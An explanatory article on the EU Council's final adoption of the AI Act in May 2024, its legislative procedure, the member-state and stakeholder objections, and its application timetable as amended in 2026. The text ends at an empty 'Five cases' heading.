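# The EU Council's final adoption of the AI Act in May 2024 and its entry into force

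## What the Council adopted and what adoption means in EU law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for the companies that develop and sell AI systems in the EU and for the businesses and public bodies that use them, with stricter rules where the risk of harm is higher. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, makes law together with the European Parliament. It gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later.

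EU law distinguishes four stages of legislation. Adoption is complete when Parliament and the Council have both approved the same text. Entry into force is the date the text becomes binding law. Application is the date from which people must obey a particular rule in it. Enforcement is an authority's power to investigate and penalise breaches, which may begin later than application. The Council's decision of 21 May 2024 completed the AI Act's adoption, and the other three stages were still to come.

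### The law in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the Council's negotiating position to December 2022 and Parliament's to June 2023. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a provisional political agreement on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

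The text they agreed has four main parts. It bans some practices outright. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the March 2024 vote, lists among them social scoring, AI that manipulates behaviour or exploits people's vulnerabilities, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predictive policing based solely on profiling a person. Police may not use biometric systems to identify people in public in real time, except in narrowly defined situations such as searching for a missing person.

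Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet certain conditions. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as recruitment, education, border control or the courts, or because it is a product that EU law already regulates or a safety component of one. High-risk systems must keep logs, be adequately accurate and allow human oversight, and their providers must assess and reduce the risks. Lighter transparency duties cover other uses. For example, people who publish deepfakes must label them.

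The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately from the systems built with them. Providers of these models must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most powerful models, those that could pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. *AI Act* (2024), the Council of the European Union's press release of 21 May, states that the law exempts systems used exclusively for military and defence purposes, as well as for research.

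### Parliament's vote and the April correction

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU). Parliament first adopts a position on the Commission's proposal and sends it to the Council. The Council can approve that position, which completes adoption in Parliament's exact wording, or adopt its own, which returns the file to Parliament for a second reading. If the two still disagree after that, the file goes to a conciliation committee. Negotiators usually settle the text before Parliament votes, and the Council of the European Union's *Ordinary legislative procedure* reports that more than 85% of such laws finish at first reading.

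The AI Act followed this shorter route. On 2 February 2024 the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, known as Coreper, endorsed the December agreement. The Council's representative undertook in a letter of the same date to approve Parliament's position. The European Parliament (2024) cited that letter in the resolution adopting its position on 13 March, so its members voted knowing that the Council meant to accept the negotiated text. They passed the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

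The December agreement was an understanding between negotiators and had no formal status under Article 294. On 13 March, Parliament voted to adopt it as its first-reading position, which the Council could then approve to adopt the Act.

In March, members had voted on a version that EU legal experts had not validated and translators had not finished, as Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) reported. The translations mattered because the EU has 24 official languages, and every language version of a regulation has equal authority. On 16 April Parliament published a corrigendum, a formal list of corrections, which fixed errors of language, numbering and cross-reference, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). Under Rule 241 of the rules of procedure then in force (European Parliament, 2023), a corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group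 or a sufficient number of members asks for a vote within 24 hours of its announcement. Nobody objected, so there was no second plenary vote, and the corrected text replaced the March version on 24 April.

Under the treaty, the Council's approval adopts the wording of Parliament's position, so Parliament had to correct mistakes before ministers acted. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch (2024) compared the final version with the previous one and found even smaller changes: corrected footnotes, lower-case letters in chapter headings and a few fixed typos.

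### The decision of 21 May

The file then returned to Coreper. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note from the Council's secretariat dated 14 May, stated that Parliament's vote reflected the compromise between the institutions and "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". The secretariat asked Coreper to confirm its agreement and to suggest that ministers approve the text as an "A" item, which is business that Coreper has already settled and that ministers pass without debate. Coreper did so on 15 May, meeting as Part 1, which is made up of the ambassadors' deputies. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) of that meeting lists the AI Act as item 16, among the items marked for no discussion. Coreper cannot adopt a law, so its approval meant only that ministers had nothing left to negotiate.

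Six days later, telecommunications ministers met in Brussels as the Council's transport, telecommunications and energy formation. The AI Act came first on the list of legislative "A" items, ahead of four laws on electricity and gas markets. The ministers held a separate policy debate that day on how to implement the EU's recently adopted digital and cybersecurity laws coherently (IEU Monitoring, 2024). It is normal for telecommunications ministers to pass energy laws, because the Council is legally a single institution and any of its formations can take a decision that Coreper has prepared.

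The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record that ministers approved the text Parliament had sent them, and that this approval completed adoption under Article 294(4) TFEU. Adoption follows automatically once the Council approves Parliament's text, and a second reading begins only if the Council declines to approve it, so there was no second reading.

Ministers could not amend the text and adopt it in one step. To change even one definition, they would have had to decline to approve Parliament's text, adopt their own position under Article 294(5) and send it back to Parliament a few weeks before the European elections of June 2024. The newly elected Parliament would then have taken up a file its predecessor had closed. France and Austria attached statements to the minutes, but these did not change the wording of the law.

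The minutes also give the Act's legal basis, Articles 16 and 114 TFEU, which empower the EU to legislate on the subject. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the version that went to ministers, explains in its third recital why it relies on both. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the single market. It is the basis for most of the Act, on the argument that diverging national rules on AI would fragment that market. Article 16, on the protection of personal data, supports a narrower group of rules, which restrict three uses of AI in law enforcement: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and assessments of the risk that a person poses. Because the Act is a regulation and not a directive, it is directly applicable in every member state under Article 288. National parliaments did not have to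 convert it into national law, though governments still had to name authorities to supervise it.

Under the ordinary procedure, the Council decides by qualified majority. *Qualified majority*, an explanatory page from the Council of the European Union, gives two conditions: at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention in effect counts as a vote against. A blocking minority needs at least four states. If fewer than four oppose a law, the population condition no longer applies, so France, Germany and Italy could not have stopped the AI Act by themselves, even though together they have well over 35% of the EU's people.

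The Council's minutes record no votes against the Act and no abstentions. They would presumably have recorded any opposition, since the same list shows Hungary voting against three of the four energy laws. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, posted the same day that the 27 member states had "unanimously adopted" the Act (reproduced in Brussels Signal, 2024). Breton had reason to present the result as a triumph, since the Commission had proposed the Act, but the minutes support his claim. Open Future's *Council approves the AI Act* also describes the decision as unanimous. The treaty did not require unanimity, and the Act would have been just as valid with the support of 15 states that together had enough of the EU's population.

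### Signature, publication and the date on the Act

The title of the text that ministers approved had blanks for the number and date. The Act was later dated 13 June 2024, more than three weeks after the Council's decision. Article 297 TFEU requires the presidents of Parliament and of the Council to sign every law that the two institutions adopt under the ordinary procedure, and the law takes its date from the signature. The Council of the European Union's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2024) for May notes in a footnote that such acts "are only considered to have been adopted" once both presidents and the two secretaries-general have signed.

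Two directives on equality bodies illustrate the convention. That summary lists both under the Council's meeting of 7 May, but only the one the Council adopted alone bears that date, while the one it adopted jointly with Parliament is dated 14 May. Three of the energy laws that ministers approved alongside the AI Act are likewise dated 13 June.

The Council uses "adopted" in two ways in its documents. In the minutes it refers to 21 May, when the Council became the second of the two lawmaking bodies to approve the Act, and in the monthly summary it refers to the moment of signature. This is why European Sources Online can say, without contradicting itself, that the co-legislators adopted the Act on 13 June and that the Council endorsed it on 21 May. The earlier date is more useful for most purposes because it marks the last political decision. The presidents' signatures only certify the text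 the institutions have already agreed.

The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, 52 days after the Council of the European Union announced on 21 May that publication would follow "in the coming days". The delay postponed the law's entry into force. Under Article 297, a law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. The AI Act specified the same twenty-day interval, so it entered into force on 1 August. The heading of the published text, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives 12 July as the date of the journal issue and 13 June as the date of the regulation.

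### Three bodies called "Council"

Many reports in May 2024 credited the wrong institution. Brussels Signal wrote that the "European Council" had approved the Act. Digital Watch made the same mistake in its headline, *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act*, and the law firm Faegre Drinker made it in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Law Society Gazette, the Irish solicitors' journal, credited "EU leaders" in *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024).

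The European Council consists of the heads of state or government, its own president and the president of the Commission. It sets the EU's general political direction but has no power to legislate, so its approval could not have completed the Act's adoption, and nobody asked for it. It was not meeting at the time either. On 15 May, the ambassadors in Part 2 of Coreper were still going through a draft agenda for the leaders' summit of 27 and 28 June. The European Council's contribution was political and came much earlier. In its conclusions of October 2020, it called for the EU to become a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI, and the Act's eighth recital cites those conclusions.

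The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the EU. On 17 May 2024, four days before the EU Council adopted the AI Act, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The two texts are easy to confuse because they cover the same subject, passed within a week of each other and came from bodies with nearly identical names. The convention is a treaty that binds only the states, or organisations such as the EU, that choose to become parties to it, whereas the AI Act places duties directly on companies and public bodies without needing such consent from each country. The EU Council's minutes for 21 May show that ministers adopted the AI Act near the top of the agenda. Under "any other business", the Commission reported on the convention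 and the Council took note.

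## The objections that remained when the Act was adopted

A minister who objects to a law can vote against it, abstain, or vote for it and attach a statement to the minutes. An abstention makes adoption as difficult as a vote against does, but a statement does not affect the count and has little legal force afterwards. In the 1991 *Antonissen* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a statement in the Council's minutes cannot be used to interpret a provision whose wording does not refer to it.

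The Council of the European Union adopted the AI Act unanimously on 21 May 2024, although Austria considered one article inconsistent with EU data protection law. Austria and France attached statements to the Act without opposing it, whereas the Council's minutes show that Hungary used a statement that day to explain one of its votes against the energy laws. Unanimity in the Council is weak evidence of agreement. According to *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, ministers who fail to get what they want tend to join the majority, which is why minutes show few votes against and few abstentions.

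### How the opposition fell away before February 2024

The resistance that came closest to stopping the Act concerned general-purpose AI models, which negotiators in 2023 usually called foundation models. In November 2023 the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, circulated a non-paper, an informal and non-binding statement of their position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the risks lie in the uses of AI and not in the technology itself, and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models.

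Under their plan, every developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its number of parameters and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. The plan would impose no sanctions at first, and the EU could introduce them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", with stricter duties for some models than for others.

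*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (Euractiv, 2023) quotes an unnamed parliamentary official who called the three governments' proposal "a declaration of war". Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, wrote that the governments did not want to hold back start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament considered it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden on smaller companies. Against the three governments' wishes, the December agreement set binding duties for model providers and divided them into two tiers.

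Belgium, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2024, presented the final text on 24 January. Most member states still had reservations, partly because they had not had time to study it. Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that several governments found the definitions inconsistent and that some wanted a smaller mandate for the AI Office, the Commission's new supervisory body. France and Germany wanted to reopen the discussion of general-purpose models. Significant changes could have endangered the agreement with Parliament, and Belgium refused to make them. According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough allies to win concessions or reject the deal.

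Germany ended the threat on 30 January, when its digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that it would support the text. Wissing's liberal party had been isolated within the governing coalition. Mangin reported in *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act* that Wissing claimed to have won improvements for small and medium-sized companies. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Wissing's spokesman told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. Italy also dropped its opposition. It was chairing the G7, where AI was a central topic, and it had no leading AI start-up to defend.

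France was the last to agree, and its ministries were divided. The economy ministry was critical of the agreement, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

On 2 February Coreper confirmed its agreement to the text. The Council's summary record lists accompanying statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. Slovakia asked for clearer definitions of critical terms and for member states to be able to regulate AI used in non-professional activities. Austria wanted stronger data protection and tighter limits on biometric surveillance, whereas France, Germany and Italy had wanted lighter regulation.

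France and Germany supported the Act wholly or largely in return for the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). The Commission promised an expert group of national authorities to help prevent duplication between the AI Act and product laws, including those on medical devices and machinery. It also promised a template for the summaries of training data that model providers must publish, and said it would allow for rapid technical progress when it updated the parameters for general-purpose models. To address concerns like Austria's, it confirmed that member states could adopt stricter rules on biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

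None of this changed the Act's articles, and Germany was promised guidance on medical devices instead of an exemption. Germany still had questions about police and border systems, France about trade secrets and Hungary about law enforcement, according to meeting documents reported in *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions* (Kroet, 2024). The French economy ministry nevertheless told Agence Europe that France had changed its position "because we have been heard" (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). Briganti, writing for the Italian news agency ANSA, judged that the governments had postponed their doubts until implementation.

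### Whether four states could have blocked the Act

France, Germany, Italy and Austria could have blocked the Act if they had acted together. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) sets the population shares for votes in 2024: 18.72% for Germany, 15.11% for France, 13.25% for Italy and 2.02% for Austria, a total of 49.10%. The other 23 states would have met the requirement of 15 states in favour, but they had only 50.90% of the population, short of the required 65%.

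| States against or abstaining | Their share of the population | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | 50.90% | Blocked |
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | 52.92% | Adopted: fewer than four opponents |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.38% | 69.62% | Adopted |
| France, Italy, Austria, Romania | 34.61% | 65.39% | Adopted |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 38.75% | 61.25% | Blocked |

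The three large states needed a fourth opponent of any size, so Malta, with 0.12% of the EU's population, would have served as well as Austria. Germany was much harder to replace because only Spain or Poland was large enough to take its place alone. This is why Wissing's announcement left France with so little leverage.

France, Germany, Italy and Austria together had enough votes to block the Act, but their differing objections made that less likely. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter duties for model developers, while Austria wanted more bans and stronger data protection. If the four had rejected the text, they would then have had to agree on what to ask Parliament to change.

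### Austria's statement, claim by claim

Austria made the same objections in February and May. The German text that the Council of the European Union circulated on 15 May still used the article numbers from Austria's February statement (*AT Protokollerklärung*), although the articles had since been renumbered. The English version in the minutes uses the new numbers.

Austria first questioned regulating policing in a law about the single market, because the need for AI and the risks of using it differ greatly between commerce and law enforcement. The Act's second legal basis, the treaty article on data protection, gave the EU the power to adopt the policing rules, but it does not settle whether they belong in a product law. Leaving them out would also have had a drawback from Austria's own point of view, since the Act would have lost its EU-wide restrictions on police use of facial recognition.

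The next objection concerned live, or "real-time", biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition on street cameras. Austria found the exceptions for the police "too far-reaching", though it acknowledged the safeguards that negotiators had added. Article 5 of the Act allows police to use these systems only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
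- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, and the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and a country may adopt stricter rules. Austria could therefore keep a complete ban at home, but it could not stop other governments from using the exceptions.

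Austria's case is stronger on "post" identification, in which police run recorded footage through a recognition system. Austria considered this just as intrusive as live identification and wanted it prohibited, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Article 26 forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and requires authorisation within 48 hours when police search for a suspect or convicted person. But police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Police investigating an offence can therefore identify someone from footage of a demonstration the next day under looser rules than would have applied to live identification during it.

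Austria also wanted the Act to ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. The Act partly bans both. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies other emotion recognition as high-risk, including its use by police or border guards. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but this ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, including by the police.

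Two further objections concerned regulatory sandboxes, test schemes in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. Article 57 protects participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Austria argued that this conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which contains no such exemption and guarantees the independence of data protection authorities. The exemption is narrower than the objection suggests, because it covers breaches of data protection law only where the data protection authority actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. Even so, an authority that has taken part can no longer decide for itself whether to impose a fine, which was Austria's point about independence.

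Article 59 allows sandbox participants to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest in a listed field such as health, energy or transport. They may use personal data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be adequate, and they must keep it in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. Austria called this a "blanket, indiscriminate" authorisation that ignored the principle of collecting and using as little data as possible. That description goes too far given these conditions, but Austria was right that the article does not distinguish ordinary personal data from sensitive categories such as health or religion.

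Finally, Austria considered the Commission's power to extend the high-risk list in Annex III too narrow to protect consumers. As Austria recognised, the Commission can add new uses within the annex's eight areas, which include education, employment and policing, but it cannot add an area. To classify virtual assistants or connected products as high-risk, it would have to propose a new law unless they fitted an existing area. The argument for the limit is that elected legislators, not the Commission, should decide how far the law's strictest duties extend.

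### What became of France's requests

France's statement welcomed the Act but held the Commission to the February declaration. The first of its three requests was to avoid duplication between the AI Act and the rules for particular sectors. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU later went further on this than the expert group France had supported. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move machinery out of most of its provisions and into the machinery sector's own rules. For other products, the Commission must publish guidelines on overlaps by 1 August 2027 and specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives enough protection for duties under the AI Act to be limited.

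The amending law also narrowed the definition of "safety component", a term the Commission had promised in 2024 to clarify in guidance. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Medical devices remain under the Act, which Wissing's ministry had opposed. The amending law's recitals give a general justification for applying the Act alongside product law: the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements product law without duplicating it. France has therefore obtained much of what it wanted for machinery, but manufacturers of other products are still waiting for the details.

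The second request was for the promised template for training-data summaries, which the Act requires to be "sufficiently detailed". France wanted the template to protect trade secrets while helping copyright holders exercise their rights. The Act does not specify how to balance these aims. *Recital 107* suggests that providers list the main data collections they used, such as large databases, and describe other sources in narrative form. After a consultation on general-purpose AI that drew about 430 responses, the AI Office (2025) presented a draft template in January 2025 and planned to adopt it in the second quarter.

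In July 2025 the Commission published the final version of the template France had wanted, shortly before the duty to provide summaries began to apply on 2 August (CADE, *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*). The duty also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. A copyright holder can learn from a summary which large collections a developer used, but not necessarily whether they included a particular book or photograph.

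France's third request was for criteria that the EU could update as models improve. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 51 met France's request by allowing the Commission to change that threshold and add other benchmarks without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. It does not guarantee that the Commission will loosen the criteria. The 2026 amendment left the threshold and this power in place.

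### Objections from civil-society groups

Digital-rights organisations, including Access Now and the network European Digital Rights, criticised the Act in spring 2024 mainly for what it still allowed police, border and security agencies to do. They had campaigned for a full ban on facial recognition in public places and feared that a ban with exceptions would legitimise the technology. The German economics ministry (BMWK, 2024) took the opposing view when Coreper approved the text, saying that the Act strictly limits remote biometric identification and prevents nationwide biometric surveillance. The critics' argument is also weaker because the Act does not itself authorise anyone to use live systems, and police need a national law before they can do so. Their argument is stronger for recorded footage, where the rules are looser.

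The groups objected that the Act gave people crossing borders less protection than others. The ban on emotion recognition does not extend to border checks. Lie detectors and tools that assess the risk a migrant poses are classed as high-risk but legal. Authorities register such systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Defenders of the Act can reply that high-risk status brings strict duties, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and that supervisors can consult the closed part of the database. But the 2026 amendment postponed most of those duties to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

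The groups' third complaint concerned the exemption for AI used exclusively for national security, which also covers private contractors. A government could invoke it to use a system that the Act otherwise bans. The legal justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little room to regulate it. The exemption does not apply when an agency uses the same system for ordinary policing, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when that happens because security agencies seldom disclose which systems they use.

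Some scholars criticize the Act's basic design. In *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025) calls the Act "a realpolitik compromise" between protecting fundamental rights and securing the expected benefits of AI, and sees its primary reliance on risk as a weakness.

### Objections from industry

German business associations accepted the Act on the day of its adoption but complained that it was unfinished. In *AI Act clears final hurdle* (2024), Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said that the law "leaves key questions unanswered" and called for practical rules for general-purpose models, little bureaucracy and no double regulation. He noted that only 13% of companies were using AI and another 33% were planning or discussing it. The Act would encourage or obstruct them depending on how governments implemented it.

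The KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) raised similar concerns on behalf of about 450 AI companies. The association said the Act had largely clarified which rules to expect, but questions about national supervision, sandboxes and technical standards remained open. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, warned that differing national interpretations of the Act would harm the European AI industry.

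Germany's economy ministry (BMWK) answered the complaint about burden by saying that low-risk applications faced only certain transparency duties, that the obligations for general-purpose models were limited, and that sandboxes would give small companies room to test new products. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) offers a broader reply, citing pharmaceuticals and aviation as fields in which strong regulation often encouraged innovation. However, companies in those fields also needed to know what compliance required.

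The associations turned out to be right on that point. In the 2026 amendment, legislators acknowledged that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

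## Entry into force, application and enforcement: which rules bind from which date

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication on 12 July, but none of its duties applied yet. Until 2 February 2025, a company could still sell a social-scoring system without breaching the Act, although data protection and anti-discrimination law applied as before.

The text that the Council of the EU approved in May 2024 left the later application dates blank, to be filled in by counting from entry into force: six months for the bans, 12 for general-purpose AI models, 24 for most other rules and 36 for AI in regulated products. The slow publication therefore delayed every rule in the Act. If the Official Journal had published the text on 31 May, the bans would have applied from December 2024. The Commission's five-year power to update parts of the Act, such as the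 list of high-risk uses, also runs from entry into force on 1 August 2024.

### The timetable

Article 113 sets the dates from which the Act's rules apply. The table compares the article's original version, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, with the version in force since July 2026, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The last column gives the date from which fines for breaking each group of rules are legally possible.

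| Rules | Original date | Current date | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose AI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 2 August 2026 |
| Governance, and all penalties except fines on model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Not applicable |
| General application, including transparency duties; fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 2 August 2026 |
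| Two bans on AI-generated sexual material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III (sensitive uses, such as recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I (regulated products, such as lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendment delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the Annex I rules by 12. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies and public bodies that supply or use them. Some related provisions, including the duty to register high-risk systems in an EU database, still apply from 2 August 2026. They have almost no practical effect until the classification rules apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then.

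The two new bans cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counts them as one ban, so its overview of the Act lists nine prohibited practices.

Articles 102 to 110 now apply from 27 July 2026 instead of 2 August 2026. They insert references to the AI Act into other EU laws, mostly on vehicles and transport. Article 110 adds the Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets consumer organisations go to court on behalf of many consumers. Consumers can therefore act on breaches without waiting for an authority to impose a fine.

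### Rules that applied before anyone could impose a fine

The original bans took effect six months before the Act's chapter on penalties. A company that sold a banned system in March 2025 was breaking the law, but no authority could fine it under the Act. Since 2 August 2025, the maximum fine for breaking a ban has been €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a small company with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €1.4 million.

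The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, both give a later date, 2 August 2026, for the start of enforcement. From August 2025 the Act provided for fines and required governments to lay down national rules on them. But most of the chapter on market surveillance, which governs how authorities investigate AI systems, had no separate start date and so applied only from August 2026. A country with its penalty rules and an authority already in place could in principle have fined a company earlier, but August 2026 is the more realistic starting point.

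Providers of general-purpose AI models had to document new models and publish summaries of their training data from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them under Article 101 until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to correct a breach also began on 2 August 2026, so until then it had to rely largely on cooperation. EU law's general rule against retroactive penalties probably protects a provider whose breach ended before August 2026, but it would not protect one still in breach afterwards.

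For the rules that start later, authorities can impose fines from the day the rules apply. This was true of the two new bans and will be true of the high-risk duties, where the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### How the high-risk dates moved

According to recital 40 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs that the lawmakers considered unjustified. These reasons are strongest for Annex III systems, whose rules were about to apply. The rules for AI in products were not due to apply for another year, and the recital adds little about them except that the two groups had always had different dates and that companies needed time to adapt.

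The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 with a more flexible timetable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally decided that enough support for compliance was available, and to Annex I systems 12 months after that decision. If the decision never came, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

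The European Parliament objected to the uncertainty of a conditional start and replaced it with fixed dates in the negotiating position it adopted on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. The final law also sets fixed dates, using the latest ones possible under the Commission's proposal. Companies can plan around these dates, whereas the proposal might have given them only six months' notice. However, the rules cannot start sooner if the standards arrive early, and a further delay in the standards will not move the dates unless the EU passes another law.

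Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reported that both institutions wanted to finish before 2 August, when the Annex III rules were due to apply. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that two groups on the right had tabled 14 amendments, but that members adopted only the negotiated text.

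The Council gave the law its final approval on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms that date, but Marcelin's timeline gives 29 May. The two presidents signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The amendment met the deadline only because the lawmakers had it enter into force on the third day after publication instead of the usual twentieth, citing the "imminent general application" of the AI Act. With the usual interval, it would have entered into force on 13 August. The Annex III rules would then have applied on 2 August as originally planned, and companies would have had to obey them for 11 days before the postponement took effect.

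### Grace periods for products already on the market

Article 111 deals with AI that was already on sale or in use when a rule began to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints the old and new wording together. The current version contains four grace periods:

- **Large EU databases:** AI components of systems such as the Schengen Information System, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2027, must comply by 31 December 2030.
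- **High-risk systems:** those on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **General-purpose AI models:** providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
- **Generators of synthetic content:** providers of systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated.

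None of these grace periods covers the bans.

The exemption for high-risk systems has no end date outside the public sector, so it matters which systems qualify. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, including AI in products, whose rules were to start a year later. The maker of an AI safety component for lifts that first went on sale in January 2027 would have had no high-risk duties at the time, but would have had to comply from August that year. The amendment removed this mismatch by linking the cut-off to the date on which "Chapter III" applies. The wording is imprecise because different parts of the chapter apply from different dates. Recital 39 of the amending law refers to the "relevant provisions", which suggests that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

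Under Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a type and model before the cut-off can keep selling units of that type and model afterwards. It needs no certificate for them as long as the design stays the same.

The Act does not list the changes that end the exemption. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification". The Act defines the latter as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems because they never had a conformity assessment. Their providers will have to judge whether a change would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied.

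This arrangement spares companies from rebuilding or withdrawing products that were legal when first sold. It also gives them a reason to sell one unit shortly before the deadline and to put off later improvements, even ones that would make the system safer. The effect will depend on the product, since a provider may be able to leave a lift's software unchanged for a decade but would soon lose customers if it never updated its hiring software.

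The amendment delayed the start of the high-risk rules but kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities. Their grace period therefore shrank from four years to two years and eight months for Annex III systems, and from three years to two for Annex I systems.

### Five cases

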